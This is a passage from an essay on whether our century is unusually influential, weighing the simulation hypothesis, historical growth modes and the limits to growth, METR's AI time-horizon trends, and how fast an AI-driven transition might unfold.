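If we are living in a computer simulation, an intelligence transition has already happened in the world that runs it. Our empty sky would not be evidence against that earlier transition, because the sky would contain whatever the programmers put there. Our era would probably not be pivotal, since the programmers could stop the simulation whenever they liked and the decisive century would be long past in their world.

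This reading assumes that a computer could have experiences like ours, which nobody has shown, and relies on guesses about what our descendants would want to study. It is also hard to think of an observation that would count against it. MacAskill's other explanation is that people often overrate the importance of their own time. This tendency has many examples in history and accounts for the same impression without simulated people.

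### Growth that can't last

Economic history is a better guide to when a transition might happen. Hanson describes it as a sequence of growth modes. Very roughly, the human economy doubled every quarter of a million years while people lived by hunting, every thousand years once they farmed, and every 15 years since the spread of industry. At least two smaller transitions have therefore happened already, the first speeding up growth about 250-fold and the second about 65-fold. A third jump of similar size would make the economy double every few weeks or months.

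Two jumps are weak evidence that there will be a third, and they also make the next transition look less exceptional. If it follows the pattern, it might be one in a series, with a more important one to come. A great change also doesn't always give much influence to the people who live through it. MacAskill mentions that farming began independently in several places within a fairly short time. The world would therefore have become agricultural whatever any one group of hunters had done.

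But the series can't continue for long, because growth has limits. MacAskill, crediting Hanson with the argument, considers an economy that grows by only 2% a year, compared with about 3.5% today. After 10,000 years it would be 10⁸⁶ times as large, or about 10¹⁹ of today's world economies for every atom in the Galaxy. At 3.5%, it would reach one of today's world economies per atom in about 4,500 years. The present period of growth must therefore be brief compared with the billions of years that civilization could last.

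MacAskill considers rapid technological progress the best argument that our time is unusually influential, because people are more likely to come across whichever invention settles the future when technology advances quickly. If there is even a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in a period of unusually fast growth, there should be at least a 10% chance that it falls within the 10,000 years or so around us. Spread evenly over 100 centuries, that leaves 0.1% for this one. This is far more than one in a million trillion, but it gives no reason to think this century is more likely to be the most influential than the one around the year 5000.

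If the economy entered a faster growth mode and doubled every month, it would grow 10⁸⁶-fold in about 24 years, so it would have to hit physical limits within a few decades. Most of the growth that ever happens could then fall within one human lifetime. People alive now would see this only if something started the faster mode soon, and the leading candidate is AI.

### What AI trends add

MacAskill wrote in 2020 that the evidence for a time of perils or a lock-in of values consisted of "merely informal arguments", supported by no data and few measured trends. He thought these arguments deserved hardly more weight than a single medical trial. Since then, researchers have begun to measure how quickly AI is improving.

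A widely used measure of AI capability is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that an AI model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on its mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

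This progress has surprised even people who study it closely. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, compared with five for the previous leader. Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecasts already felt much too conservative. But the 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% range from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the tests contained few tasks that long.

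The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the trend in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. However, Fithian (2026) writes in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

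If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months from 27 hours, it would pass a working year of 2,000 hours in just under two years, and a 40-year career in about three and a half. Real work may lag well behind the tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compares extrapolated horizons at an 80% success rate with internal data from OpenAI and Google. The extrapolations are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant gap of 40 times would delay a transition by only about five doublings, or 19 months. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October, and if that continues, the delay will keep growing.

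The gains are also uneven. The research group Epoch AI found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so companies can train models by trial and error. METR also tested models on tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These weaknesses matter for an intelligence transition because designing a better AI includes choosing what to research.

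The most direct sign of such a transition would be AI that speeds up AI research. Newsroom America reports that a METR study suggests AI might be doubling the pace of progress at the AI company Anthropic. But the study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore can't check how strong it is.

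MacAskill has changed his mind about much of this. In a 2025 interview with the careers advice group 80,000 Hours, he said that people who reason from the details of a technology had made better predictions since 2017 than people who expect broad trends to continue, citing COVID, solar power and AI. He also argued that the next five to ten years in particular are unusual. AI is growing from a tiny part of the economy into a large one, which can happen only once, so investment in it can't keep rising this fast. This resembles the argument that growth can't last 10,000 years, but it applies to a period of about a decade. He acknowledged that superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, don't share many of his views.

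How far the trends should change anyone else's estimate depends on their prior. Suppose we would have a 90% chance of seeing progress like this in the century of a transition and a 1% chance in any other century, a likelihood ratio of 90 to 1. Someone who began at 1 in 1,000, because they thought a transition was equally likely at any time in the next 100,000 years, would end at about 8%, and someone who began with Ord's 1 in 40 would end at about 70%. With a prior of one in a million trillion, even a likelihood ratio of a trillion to 1 would raise the probability only to one in a million.

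All of this is evidence about when AI might match human researchers. Time horizons don't measure whether the results of a transition would last, or whether people could affect them. AI might transform the economy and leave the long-term future as open as industrialization did. Or it might settle that future in our time, making this the decisive period, but with the same outcome whatever anyone did.

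A fast transition could also leave people less able to influence it. *Preparing for the intelligence explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) considers what would happen if AI drove a century of technological progress in a decade or less. In the interview, MacAskill imagined the last hundred years at that speed. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted little more than a day, and the bombing of Hiroshima would have come three months after the Manhattan Project began. People in government would not think ten times faster. The people with the most influence over the transition might then be those who prepare for it in the years before it starts.
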